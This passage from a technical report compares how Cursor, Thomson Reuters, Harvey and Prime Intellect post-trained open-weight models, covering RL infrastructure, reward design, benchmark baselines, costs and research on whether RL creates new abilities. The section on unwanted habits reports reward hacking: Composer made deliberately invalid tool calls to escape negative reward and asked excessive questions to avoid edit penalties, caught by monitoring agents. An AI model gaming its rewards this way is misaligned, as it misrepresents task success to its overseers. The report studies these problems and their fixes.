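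Cassano and Rush compared the trained summaries with those from a carefully written prompt thousands of tokens long. The prompted summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens, while the trained ones were about 1,000 tokens long and caused half as much error on CursorBench. In one test, an early version of the model worked for 170 turns to adapt the game Doom to an unusual processor, and summarised more than 100,000 tokens of work in about 1,000. *Self-Sum*, a paper from outside Cursor, similarly found that agents trained to decide when and what to summarise did better than agents that followed fixed rules or made no summaries.

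### Keeping training and sampling consistent

The reinforcement learning update assumes that the trainer has the probability the model assigned to each token when generating it. This is hard to guarantee in practice. Waiting for every rollout to finish before each update would leave many chips idle, so Cursor generates rollouts and updates the weights at the same time. By the time a long rollout ends, the model in training may be several updates ahead of the one that began it.

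Cursor keeps this gap small by sending new weights after every update, even to rollouts still in progress. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so the company sends just the compressed differences, which take up a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

Sampling and training run in separate programs, which can compute different probabilities for the same token even when the weights are the same. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny numerical difference may make the router pick different experts, which can change a token's probability considerably. Cursor therefore records which experts process each token during sampling and makes the trainer use the same ones. If the trainer's router gives a recorded expert a very low score, Cursor replaces that expert with one the router scores higher.

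Cursor stores some numbers in a 4-bit format to speed up sampling. It also found that a faster but less exact form of division in that format made training diverge after about a hundred updates.

Chen and colleagues let rollouts come from a model up to five versions old. To correct for the difference, they use GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), which calculates a ratio for each rollout:

s_i = (π(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x))^(1/|y_i|)

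The ratio is the current probability of the whole rollout divided by its probability when it was sampled, adjusted for its length |y_i|. If the log-probability of a 1,000-token rollout has risen by 10, the ratio is e^0.01, or about 1.01. The method limits the ratio's effect on the update so that no single rollout changes the model too much. Chen and colleagues take the old probabilities from the sampling software because recalculating them in the trainer could introduce new errors.

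### Unwanted habits and how Cursor corrected them

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward, even if the developer did not intend it. During training, Composer 2 began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times the terminal was the only one of its tools it used. Cursor monitored the model for such behaviours and added rewards to discourage them. It also penalised the model for creating to-do lists and leaving them unfinished. The company does not report how much these corrections helped.

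In a separate kind of training, Cursor turns users' reactions in live customer sessions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In tests with Composer 1.5, 2.28 per cent more of the agent's edits stayed in the users' code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

With this method, the model also learned two ways to avoid a bad score. One was to make an invalid tool call when it was likely to fail the task. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained such a call, so the model received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting these examples as failures.

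The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of writing risky code. Questions are often appropriate, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Harder tasks led models to find more elaborate workarounds. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the original tests pass. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) by working out the format of a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. *Cursor Fits Its Model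 to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has not disclosed which model generates these tasks.

Cursor used monitoring agents to find the tricks. The reward alone would not have revealed them, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are less likely to reward cheating, but the broken tool calls and excessive questions show that training on real sessions does not prevent it.

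A single reward for a long session may do little to correct a recurring mistake, such as calling a missing tool, because one failed call barely changes the reward when hundreds of others succeed. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added a method that targets individual mistakes. It inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities for the next tokens. It then trains the model, at that point only, to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

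### Thomson's rewards for legal research

A program can test code, but it can't fully check a legal argument. Chen and colleagues used both automatic checks and language-model judges. The judges needed 32 dedicated chips throughout both rounds of reinforcement learning.

For tasks such as drafting a contract, the judge scores four to six separate criteria from 1 to 7, and the reward is based on their geometric mean. An answer that scores 7, 7, 7 and 1 has an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of only 4.3, so high scores on some criteria can't fully make up for a serious weakness in another. An answer that is not the type of document requested gets zero.

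Research reports receive separate scores for their citations. Automatic checks establish whether each cited source exists, whether its written reference and web link lead to the same document, and whether the format is correct. Another score discourages the model from citing the same source repeatedly:

D = (number of different sources) / Σ√n_i

Here n_i is the number of times the report cites source i. Citing one source twice gives a score of 0.71, and citing two sources once each gives 1. The square root makes the penalty mild, since a good report may need to cite an important case more than once.

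The most demanding score measures whether the sources support what the report says. A judge breaks the report into individual claims and checks each one against the sources cited in the same paragraph. A supported claim scores 1, a partly supported one 0.5, an uncited one 0.1, one with an irrelevant source 0.05, and one that its source contradicts 0. The reward is the average of these scores. A claim without its own support can still get full marks if it follows from other claims the judge has already verified. An irrelevant citation scores less than no citation, so the model gains nothing by attaching sources at random.

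During the first round of reinforcement learning for the smaller Thomson model, the share of claims directly supported by their cited sources rose from about 47 to 65 per cent. Uncited claims fell from 13 to about 1 per cent, and claims with irrelevant sources fell from 19 to 14 per cent. The share of claims contradicted by their sources rose to 9 per cent partway through but ended close to where it began.

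These figures show that the model learned to do what it was rewarded for, but they come from the same judge that supplied the reward, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's particular standards. Much of the improvement also came from giving sources for claims that would otherwise have had none, which is easier than finding better evidence. A claim can also match its source but still be bad legal advice, for example if a later ruling has replaced the one it cites.

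The first round used single-step tasks, including individual decisions from recorded research sessions. The second used complete research sessions in a simpler harness than the product's. Thomson's research system has separate roles for planning, searching, summarising and writing, each with a different prompt, which makes group comparisons difficult because the rollouts in a group need to start from the same prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a single agent to do the whole job, then tested it in the full system. In 45 comparisons, the factual support score rose from 0.62 to 0.80 and completeness from 0.71 to 0.79, while conciseness fell slightly. Training in the product's own harness, as Cursor does, is probably safer where it is practical, but these results suggest that skills can carry over from a simpler one.

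### Training specialists and combining them

Reinforcement learning on many subjects at once can improve one skill at the expense of another. In 2026, several developers began instead to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, and then teach a single model to imitate them. Interconnects calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation and traces it to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that used about six specialists. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten.

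The developer first trains each specialist with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its own field. The general model, or student, then attempts tasks from all the fields. For each attempt, the relevant specialist calculates its own probabilities for every next token, given what the student has written so far. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

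KL = Σ_v π(v) log(π(v) / π_teacher(v))

The sum covers every possible next token v. π(v) is the student's probability for that token and π_teacher(v) is the specialist's. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the specialist gives 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is 0.31. The difference is zero when their probabilities match. Cursor uses the same kind of loss for its hints, but with the model itself as the teacher.

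This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one reward for an entire session. The student also learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes, and not just from polished solutions. Separate teams can also work on the specialists at the same time.

But Nvidia found that specialists from very different training pipelines did not combine well. It suspects that each had learned its own style of reasoning, so a specialist's feedback became less reliable when the student wrote in an unfamiliar style. Nvidia combined its specialists in two rounds, which worked better than combining them all at once. As Timbers reads the published results, though, the final model was usually still somewhat behind the specialists in their own fields.

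It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from learning on the student's own attempts. Microsoft AI used a simpler method for MAI-Thinking-1. It trained three specialists, fine-tuned one model on their written solutions, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Timbers says he has not seen clear evidence of how much better the newer method is. Interconnects prepared its summary of these recipes with AI assistance, so developers who want to copy one should check the original technical reports.

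Neither Composer 2 nor Thomson combined specialists in this way. Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation because it requires a stronger teacher, which the student usually can't surpass. This is less of a problem when developers train their own teachers, because each teacher needs to be stronger only in its own field. Developers who build on an open-weight model can also start every specialist from the same checkpoint, which should reduce the mismatch that Nvidia encountered. The main obstacle is cost, since each specialist needs its own round of reinforcement learning.

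## Measuring what the new model gained and lost

Rising rewards show that a model is getting better at its training tasks, but not how far it has moved beyond the model the developer downloaded. A high benchmark score doesn't show this either, since the starting model may have scored nearly as high. The figure that matters is the change under identical conditions:

gain = S(derived, c) − S(starting, c)

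Here S is a benchmark score and c is the test conditions, such as the test version, harness, prompts, tools and grader. If a developer copies the starting model's score from another source, the result mixes the effect of the training with the effect of any difference in test conditions.

Both models also need a broad set of tests, because forgetting can affect skills that have nothing to do with the new subject.

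### Composer 2 and its two baselines

Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 in its own harness and also listed the scores Moonshot had reported. Terminal-Bench measures how well a model works on a command line, and SWE-bench Multilingual measures how well it fixes bugs in several programming languages.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot reported | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
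| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 or 10.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 8.6 or 0.7 |

Whether Composer 2 improved a good deal or hardly at all on SWE-bench Multilingual depends on the baseline. It scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi when both ran in Cursor's harness, but Cursor had trained Composer 2 in that harness and Moonshot had not trained Kimi for it. Cursor's prompt asked the model only to solve the GitHub issue, without telling it to write or run tests. In Moonshot's set-up, Kimi could already fix 73 per cent of the bugs, so much of the gain may come from learning to do the same work in Cursor's. That is useful to Cursor's customers, but it is weak evidence that the model became better at fixing bugs. Cursor itself describes the two models' performance on this test as similar.

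No fixed correction can remove the effect of the harness, because the effect varies by model and by test. On the same test, GLM-5 scored 6.4 points lower in Cursor's harness than its developer had reported, while two Claude Opus models scored 2.0 and 2.4 points lower. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5 scored 3.4 points higher in Cursor's harness. It would be best to run both Kimi and Composer 2 in both harnesses, but Cursor gives no score for Composer 2 in Moonshot's harness.

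The largest gain, 25.3 points, was on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and has a much shorter description. The tasks are also private, so a model can't have memorised the answers from public code. But Cursor designed both the test and the training environment to resemble its product, and outsiders can't repeat the test. The gain is therefore good evidence that the model improved for Cursor's users, but it doesn't reliably show how well the model would do elsewhere.

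CursorBench also changes over time. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, gives Composer 2 a score of 52.2 on a harder version of the test, on which Composer 2.5 scored 63.2. The newer model therefore gained 11.0 points. Comparing 63.2 with Composer 2's score of 61.3 on the earlier version would understate the gain as 1.9 points.

Composer 2.5 provides better evidence of improved bug fixing. It scored 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 6.8 points above even Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5.

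Independent tests show that the harness can affect rankings. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Composer 2.5 at 63 on its index of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in OpenAI's, but Composer 2.5 beat both models when they ran in Cursor's. Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own products, so outsiders can't easily test it in a rival's harness.

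### What makes up Thomson's gain

Chen and colleagues ran Thomson and its starting model with the same harness and prompts, which avoids the problem of two baselines. They also tested Snowdon, an intermediate version whose values they had edited before midtraining. The table shows the results for the larger model.

| Tests | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
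| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Long context | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |

The overall average gives equal weight to 24 scores, ten of them legal. Long context rose by 22.3 points and political neutrality by 45.8, and together they account for just over half of the 5.5-point gain in the average. The other 22 scores rose by an average of about 2.9 points.

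The long-context gain is suspicious because nearly all of it was already there in Snowdon, and editing a model's values is unlikely to teach it to read long documents. Thomson's smaller version started from a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, which scored 73.8 on the same tests, and training raised that by only 0.3 points. Something other than reading ability may have lowered the larger Qwen's score, such as the format or length of its answers. Someone could check this by reading the answers that the grader marked wrong.

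The legal gains are more convincing but uneven. Thomson gained about 15 points on both Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), in which the model must produce finished legal documents, and ContractScrub, a contract test. On the other five legal benchmarks in the set, it gained an average of 2.9 points, though its score on one, a set of law-school exam questions, fell slightly.

The choice of baseline also matters for the research reports. Chen and colleagues emphasise the improvement from Snowdon to Thomson. In legal research, the score for how well the sources support the report's claims rose from 0.71 to 0.83. But Qwen had scored 0.85, so this part of the training mostly restored what the values edit had damaged. Thomson's support scores in tax and journalism were also slightly below Qwen's. Thomson's reports were more complete than Qwen's in all three fields, with the completeness score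 in tax rising from 0.63 to 0.75.

The smaller Thomson model outperformed its starting model on both measures in legal and tax research, and its support score in tax rose from 0.68 to 0.89. Its overall average rose by only 2.9 points, from 71.7 to 74.6.

### How much Thomson forgot

Chen and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely eliminates forgetting, and they describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting. Their results for general knowledge and reasoning support this conclusion. Thomson's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.3 points, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 1.8. Its score on AIME 2026 fell by 3.3 points, which is equivalent to one problem out of 30.

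The coding loss is harder to dismiss. The larger model's score on SWE-bench Pro barely changed, but its score on Terminal-Bench fell from 54.0 to 48.3. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the drop is about five tasks and could be partly chance. But the smaller model's score also fell, from 45.2 to 40.5. In both models, most or all of the loss was already present after the values edit, and later training did little to reverse it.

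The change in factuality is less clear. Thomson scored 2.5 points below Qwen, but two of the three test scores in this category hardly changed, so any loss must have come from the third test, which includes questions that the supplied text can't answer. However, figures from a separate experiment imply that Qwen scored 71.6 on factuality, not 76.2, which would mean that Thomson gained 2.1 points. If Qwen's score can vary this much within one report, small differences in either direction are weak evidence.

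The team could also better protect the skills it measured during training. It monitored forgetting with small samples from existing benchmarks, some of which reappear in the final tests. The coding samples covered short programs and tool calls but not long terminal sessions, where the clearest loss appeared. Scores held up well on other tests that the team had not monitored, including GPQA Diamond and GDPval, a set of office tasks. The evidence therefore supports the more modest claim that Thomson kept most of Qwen's general skills but became somewhat worse at working in a terminal.

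### The blind preference study

Chen and colleagues also asked 35 attorney editors to compare Thomson with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The editors wrote 3,035 requests like those they would make in their daily work, about two-thirds of them legal. For each request, they chose between two responses without knowing which system had produced each.

The editors preferred Thomson in 53 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 29 to 33 per cent. Thomson's lead was usually larger on legal requests. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, it won 64 per cent of the legal comparisons and lost 28 per cent, but won 43 per cent of the general ones and lost 40 per cent. The editors rated its legal answers as more complete and more useful than its rivals', but about equally sound.

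These results describe whole systems. Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the rival models could search only the open web. A lawyer might prefer Thomson's answer because the model reasons better or because it found a case its rival couldn't access. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to compare what competing institutions can offer in practice.

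Comparisons between the full system and reduced versions of Thomson were meant to isolate the effect of the tools. On legal requests, the full system won 57 per cent and lost 24 per cent of comparisons with a version that had only news search. Against the model alone, it won 41 per cent and lost 40 per cent. The second result is puzzling, because if the legal databases were the main advantage, the full system should have clearly beaten the model alone too. Perhaps news search makes legal answers worse, or the full system's more detailed instructions don't always help.

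Neither comparison shows what the training contributed, because the study did not include the original Qwen3.5-397B. To measure that contribution, the editors would have had to compare Thomson with the original model, giving both the same tools and instructions.

### Tenet and INTELLECT-3

The published results for Tenet come from Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* and from its training partner, Fireworks AI.

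| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet | Source of Kimi K3's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB | 10.8 | 19.7 | Vals AI, an outside evaluator |
| LAB: Contracts | 9.3 | 11.3 | Harvey |
| APEX Agents (corporate law) | 58.8 | 74.0 | Mercor, which made the test |
| Redline Bench (contract negotiation) | 49.3 | 55.5 | Crosby, which made the test |

Harvey ran APEX Agents in its own harness, while Kimi K3's published score came from Mercor's. When Harvey ran Kimi K3 in the same harness as Tenet, it scored 67.5. Tenet's gain under similar conditions was therefore 6.5 points, not 15.2, and more than half of the apparent improvement came from the harness. Here too, the effect varied between models, as Harvey's harness raised Claude Fable 5's score but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's.

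The comparison on Redline Bench is probably fairer than the one on LAB, because Harvey used Crosby's standard harness. On LAB, Harvey gave Tenet an extra tool for finishing a task, which may have contributed to the gain.

A LAB task has about 50 criteria on average, and a model passes only if it meets every one. If a model met each criterion independently with a probability of 95.6 per cent, it would pass 0.956⁵⁰, or about 10.5 per cent, of tasks. Raising the probability to 96.8 per cent would raise the pass rate to 19.7 per cent. Real criteria are not independent, but the example shows how a small improvement in average quality can almost double the number of tasks passed. Chen and colleagues give Kimi K3 a score of 83.7 on LAB, presumably because they count the criteria it met instead of the tasks it passed.

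The result for LAB: Contracts is much weaker evidence. Its held-out set has 50 tasks, so a 2-point gain corresponds to one task.

Harvey reports that Tenet kept its legal knowledge. On the hard questions in PRBench, a test of professional reasoning, its score rose from 36.0 to 36.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Harvey's tests cover almost nothing outside legal and other professional work, so they can't show whether Tenet became worse at, for example, programming or mathematics.

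Another Harvey experiment separates the effect of training from that of the harness more clearly. GLM-5.2 reviewed the documents behind a company merger, using a harness that let it delegate reading to other agents. With the same harness, the model met 46.1 per cent of the criteria before further training and 60.1 per cent after it.

INTELLECT-3 was post-trained from the same base model as GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai developed and post-trained itself. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) compare the two finished models in *INTELLECT-3*. The results show which company's post-training did better on the tests, but not how much either one added to the base model, because the report does not give scores for the base.

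| Test | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.9 | 81.9 |

Prime Intellect's version did better on all four tests and on two others. Part of this improvement may come from DeepSeek-R1, because the company began with supervised fine-tuning on about 217 billion tokens, and the main sources contained reasoning written by that model. Reinforcement learning followed, and scores were still rising when it ended. The training also covered web research and software engineering, but the published comparison has no test of either.

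### Money and compute

Thomson's final training run took 87,842 chip-hours at about $5 each, for a total of less than $450,000. That was about 1 per cent of the estimated $40 million total development cost, which includes staff, experiments, outside suppliers and payments to legal and other experts. Most of the $40 million went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse.

Another institution would probably pay something between the two figures. It could copy the published recipe and skip many of the experiments, but it would still need its own data and tests. Thomson Reuters' experts prepared more than 11,000 test items, and another field would need new ones.

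Harvey trained only a LoRA correction, but its chips would have supplied nearly 220,000 chip-hours if they had run continuously for the two months, about two and a half times as many as Thomson's final run used. Harvey's Tenet costs almost the same to run as Kimi K3, at $5.92 per LAB task compared with $5.62.

Cursor's savings on running costs are much larger. Artificial Analysis found that Composer 2.5 in its fast mode cost an average of $0.44 per coding task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting.

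Cursor describes its training budget in shares of compute instead of dollars. Dataconomy reproduces a post from 20 March 2026 in which Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor confirms the second-hand report that its own training accounted for 85 per cent of the compute. If the company counted the compute for Kimi, the base model, in the same way both times, its own training used about 3 times as much compute as the base for Composer 2 and 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5.

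These shares of compute don't measure how much of the model's ability came from Cursor, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts. Robinson attributed the large difference between Composer 2's benchmark results and Kimi's to the division of compute, but on SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored nearly the same as Moonshot had reported for Kimi.

A developer can also get part of the gain without training, by using more compute for each answer. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had the original Qwen write three answers and combine them into a fourth. Its average on four groups of tests rose from 65.1 to 71.2, almost as high as Thomson's 71.9 with a single answer. The method uses about four times as much compute per question, so training becomes the better choice as the number of questions grows. Thomson remained ahead when it used the same method,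 averaging 73.9.

### Missing comparisons

None of the four developers has published results from applying one full recipe to starting models from different companies. Thomson Reuters came closest, but both of its starting models were Qwen models, and the average gains for the two were quite different. It is therefore hard to know how much of a gain comes from the recipe and how much from the weaknesses of the starting model.

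Cursor also did not report benchmark scores for a version of Composer 2 without midtraining, and every version in its experiment with a smaller Qwen model was midtrained. So outsiders can't tell how much of Composer 2's gains came from midtraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

Repeated training runs would show how much the results vary by chance. Cursor averaged several passes through CursorBench, which makes the score of one finished model more reliable. It does not show whether a second training run would produce an equally good model. Repeating a run at full size is expensive, but a developer could do it with a smaller model.

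The most useful missing comparison may be with a newer starting model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, averaged 77.2 on Chen and colleagues' tests, compared with 78.5 for Thomson. On the legal tests, the averages were 78.1 and 78.4. A company that switched from Qwen3.5 to GLM-5.2 would have gained nearly as much on these averages as Thomson did, but without the same control over the model's values or future changes. Thomson Reuters could also apply its recipe to GLM-5.2, but a stronger starting model might improve less.

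## Whether later training creates new abilities

Composer 2, Thomson and Tenet all scored higher than their starting models on some benchmarks, but the scores alone don't show whether training created new abilities. Training may have taught the models to solve problems they could never solve before, or it may have made them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether later training creates new abilities, mostly over reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. One side holds that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more likely to produce answers it could already reach, an effect known as elicitation or sharpening. The other holds that it can extend the range of problems the model can solve. If the first view is right, the starting model sets a limit that more reinforcement learning won't raise,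 and a developer building on an open-weight model will need midtraining or distillation to go beyond it.

### Measuring success over many attempts

Both sides rely on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems, and with k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the starting model solves each on 2 per cent of attempts. The trained model solves the first on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

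| Model | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if it has only one attempt, but the starting model overtakes it at 35 attempts.

In practice, researchers don't know p. They let the model make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how many of the possible selections of k attempts would include at least one success:

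pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four attempts is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

A high pass@128 is useful in practice only if the correct attempt can be identified, for example by running a set of tests on a program. Lucky guesses can also inflate the score. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one about 12 per cent of the time in 128 attempts and about 64 per cent in 1,024. Real models don't guess at random, but Sun and colleagues found that Llama and OctoThinker often reached correct answers in mathematics through invented steps.

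### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base models. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem. When models had tens or hundreds of attempts and needed only one to be correct, the base models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for questions about images.

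In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 kept falling. Success rates on individual problems may explain this. After training, a Qwen model solved more problems nearly every time, but it also failed every time on more problems. The base model could also solve almost all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve.

Yue and colleagues then measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model. It was low, within the range for answers that the base model itself tended to write. They concluded that the trained model was using reasoning that the base model could already produce.

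Yue and colleagues also considered whether the base models had succeeded by guessing. They read the answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved and found at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and for 5 of 6 hard AIME problems. A guess is even less likely to pass a full set of programming tests. The trained models' lack of variety also does not fully explain why they fall behind the base models at large k. A trained model still fell behind when the researchers raised the randomness of its sampling to match the base model's variety.

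By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its reasoning) still scored well above its base model as the number of attempts allowed per problem, k, grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, while the reinforcement learning methods of the time did not create them.

This is good evidence that several trained models solved fewer problems within a fixed number of attempts, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. The perplexity test covered only two problems, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result, and suggest that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns to discover new strategies. With each of the six algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1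 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, which leaves a good deal of room for improvement within the base model's existing range.

### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Other researchers have looked for new abilities on tasks that base models handle badly. For example, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models had serious limitations, according to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025). This is evidence against a general limit, but with existing models it is hard to prove that an ability was absent, because outsiders rarely know what was in the pretraining data.

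Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, each with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of synthetic problems. Each problem is a chain of arithmetic operations told as a story, for example about animals in a zoo. Problems with more operations are harder, and the pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final number were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

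They then used 200,000 samples for reinforcement learning, drawn from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, training on any of these ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, training with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by as much as 42 per cent. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were outside that training range and almost never solved by the pretrained model.

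Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are difficult but sometimes solvable by the model. They think Yue and colleagues saw no such gains because pretraining had already covered ordinary mathematics and programming well. Their explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it for Qwen as they can for models trained entirely on synthetic problems.

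A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of a new type of story. When the share was zero or 0.1 per cent, reinforcement learning did not carry the model's arithmetic skills over to the new setting. At 1 per cent, it did, even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. For the longer problems, many correct solutions had structures unlike those in the familiar setting, so the model was doing more than copying old solutions with new nouns.

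They also divided a fixed amount of compute between midtraining and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending 20 per cent on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems in that range, while spending 80 per cent worked better on longer problems. Midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the longer problems. This agrees with OctoThinker, where midtraining made Llama respond better to reinforcement learning.

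The experiment shows cause and effect more clearly than any comparison of commercial models can, but it tested only very small models on one kind of arithmetic. The new ability consisted of longer combinations of familiar operations. It is unclear how far the result applies to tasks such as legal argument, where the steps are harder to separate and check.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers choose tasks the model usually fails on the first attempt but sometimes solves when given many attempts, and update the selection as the model improves. Matching tasks to a model's progress is called *curriculum learning*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for this approach.

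Tasks that are too hard give the model nothing to learn from. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to produce a particular film quotation by rewarding only the exact words. Qwen2-7B, which started with a success rate of about 3.5 per cent, learned the quotation after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 per cent and never learned it. If attempts are sampled in groups of eight, a group with no successes produces no update. About 25 per cent of groups will contain a success when the success rate is 3.5 per cent, but only about 4 per cent will when it is 0.5 per cent.

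Clay and colleagues report that a more detailed reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. When the target was a quotation, they based the reward on how many edits separated the model's output from it. For an AIME problem, they gave partial credit for five steps of a known solution. These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning can never teach anything new. However, such rewards guide the model towards an answer the researchers already have, so the method is more like teaching from examples than independent discovery.

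### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual order of the training stages affects the result. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 20 per cent of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

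After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens onward, it did about as well as the standard two-stage method, even though the model had never seen a worked solution during post-training. But results from before 10 billion tokens were fragile. For those checkpoints, the team ran reinforcement learning with four random seeds and reported the best result, according to its February 2026 blog post. In one comparison, two runs had nearly identical training rewards, but one improved on GSM8K while the other's pass@1 barely changed and its pass@32 fell.

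On MATH, a harder benchmark, direct reinforcement learning raised scores by 5 to 10 points but did not match supervised fine-tuning. A 4-billion-parameter model started from higher scores but did not gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain, and direct reinforcement learning then matched supervised fine-tuning. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model's earlier training data made a large difference.

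Bansal and colleagues define sharpening as pass@1 rising while pass@k at larger k changes little or falls, and expansion as both rising. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, they found expansion, with both pass@1 and pass@32 rising on GSM8K. When it came after supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. They suggest that sharpening results mostly from the earlier fine-tuning, because the model has already seen solutions to the same questions.

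This can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, who found sharpening in mathematics models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. One explanation may be that Qwen's base models had already seen many worked solutions in pretraining. The number of attempts is another possible explanation, because Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, while many of Yue and colleagues' base models overtook the trained ones only at higher values of k. A test with several hundred attempts per problem could help distinguish these explanations.

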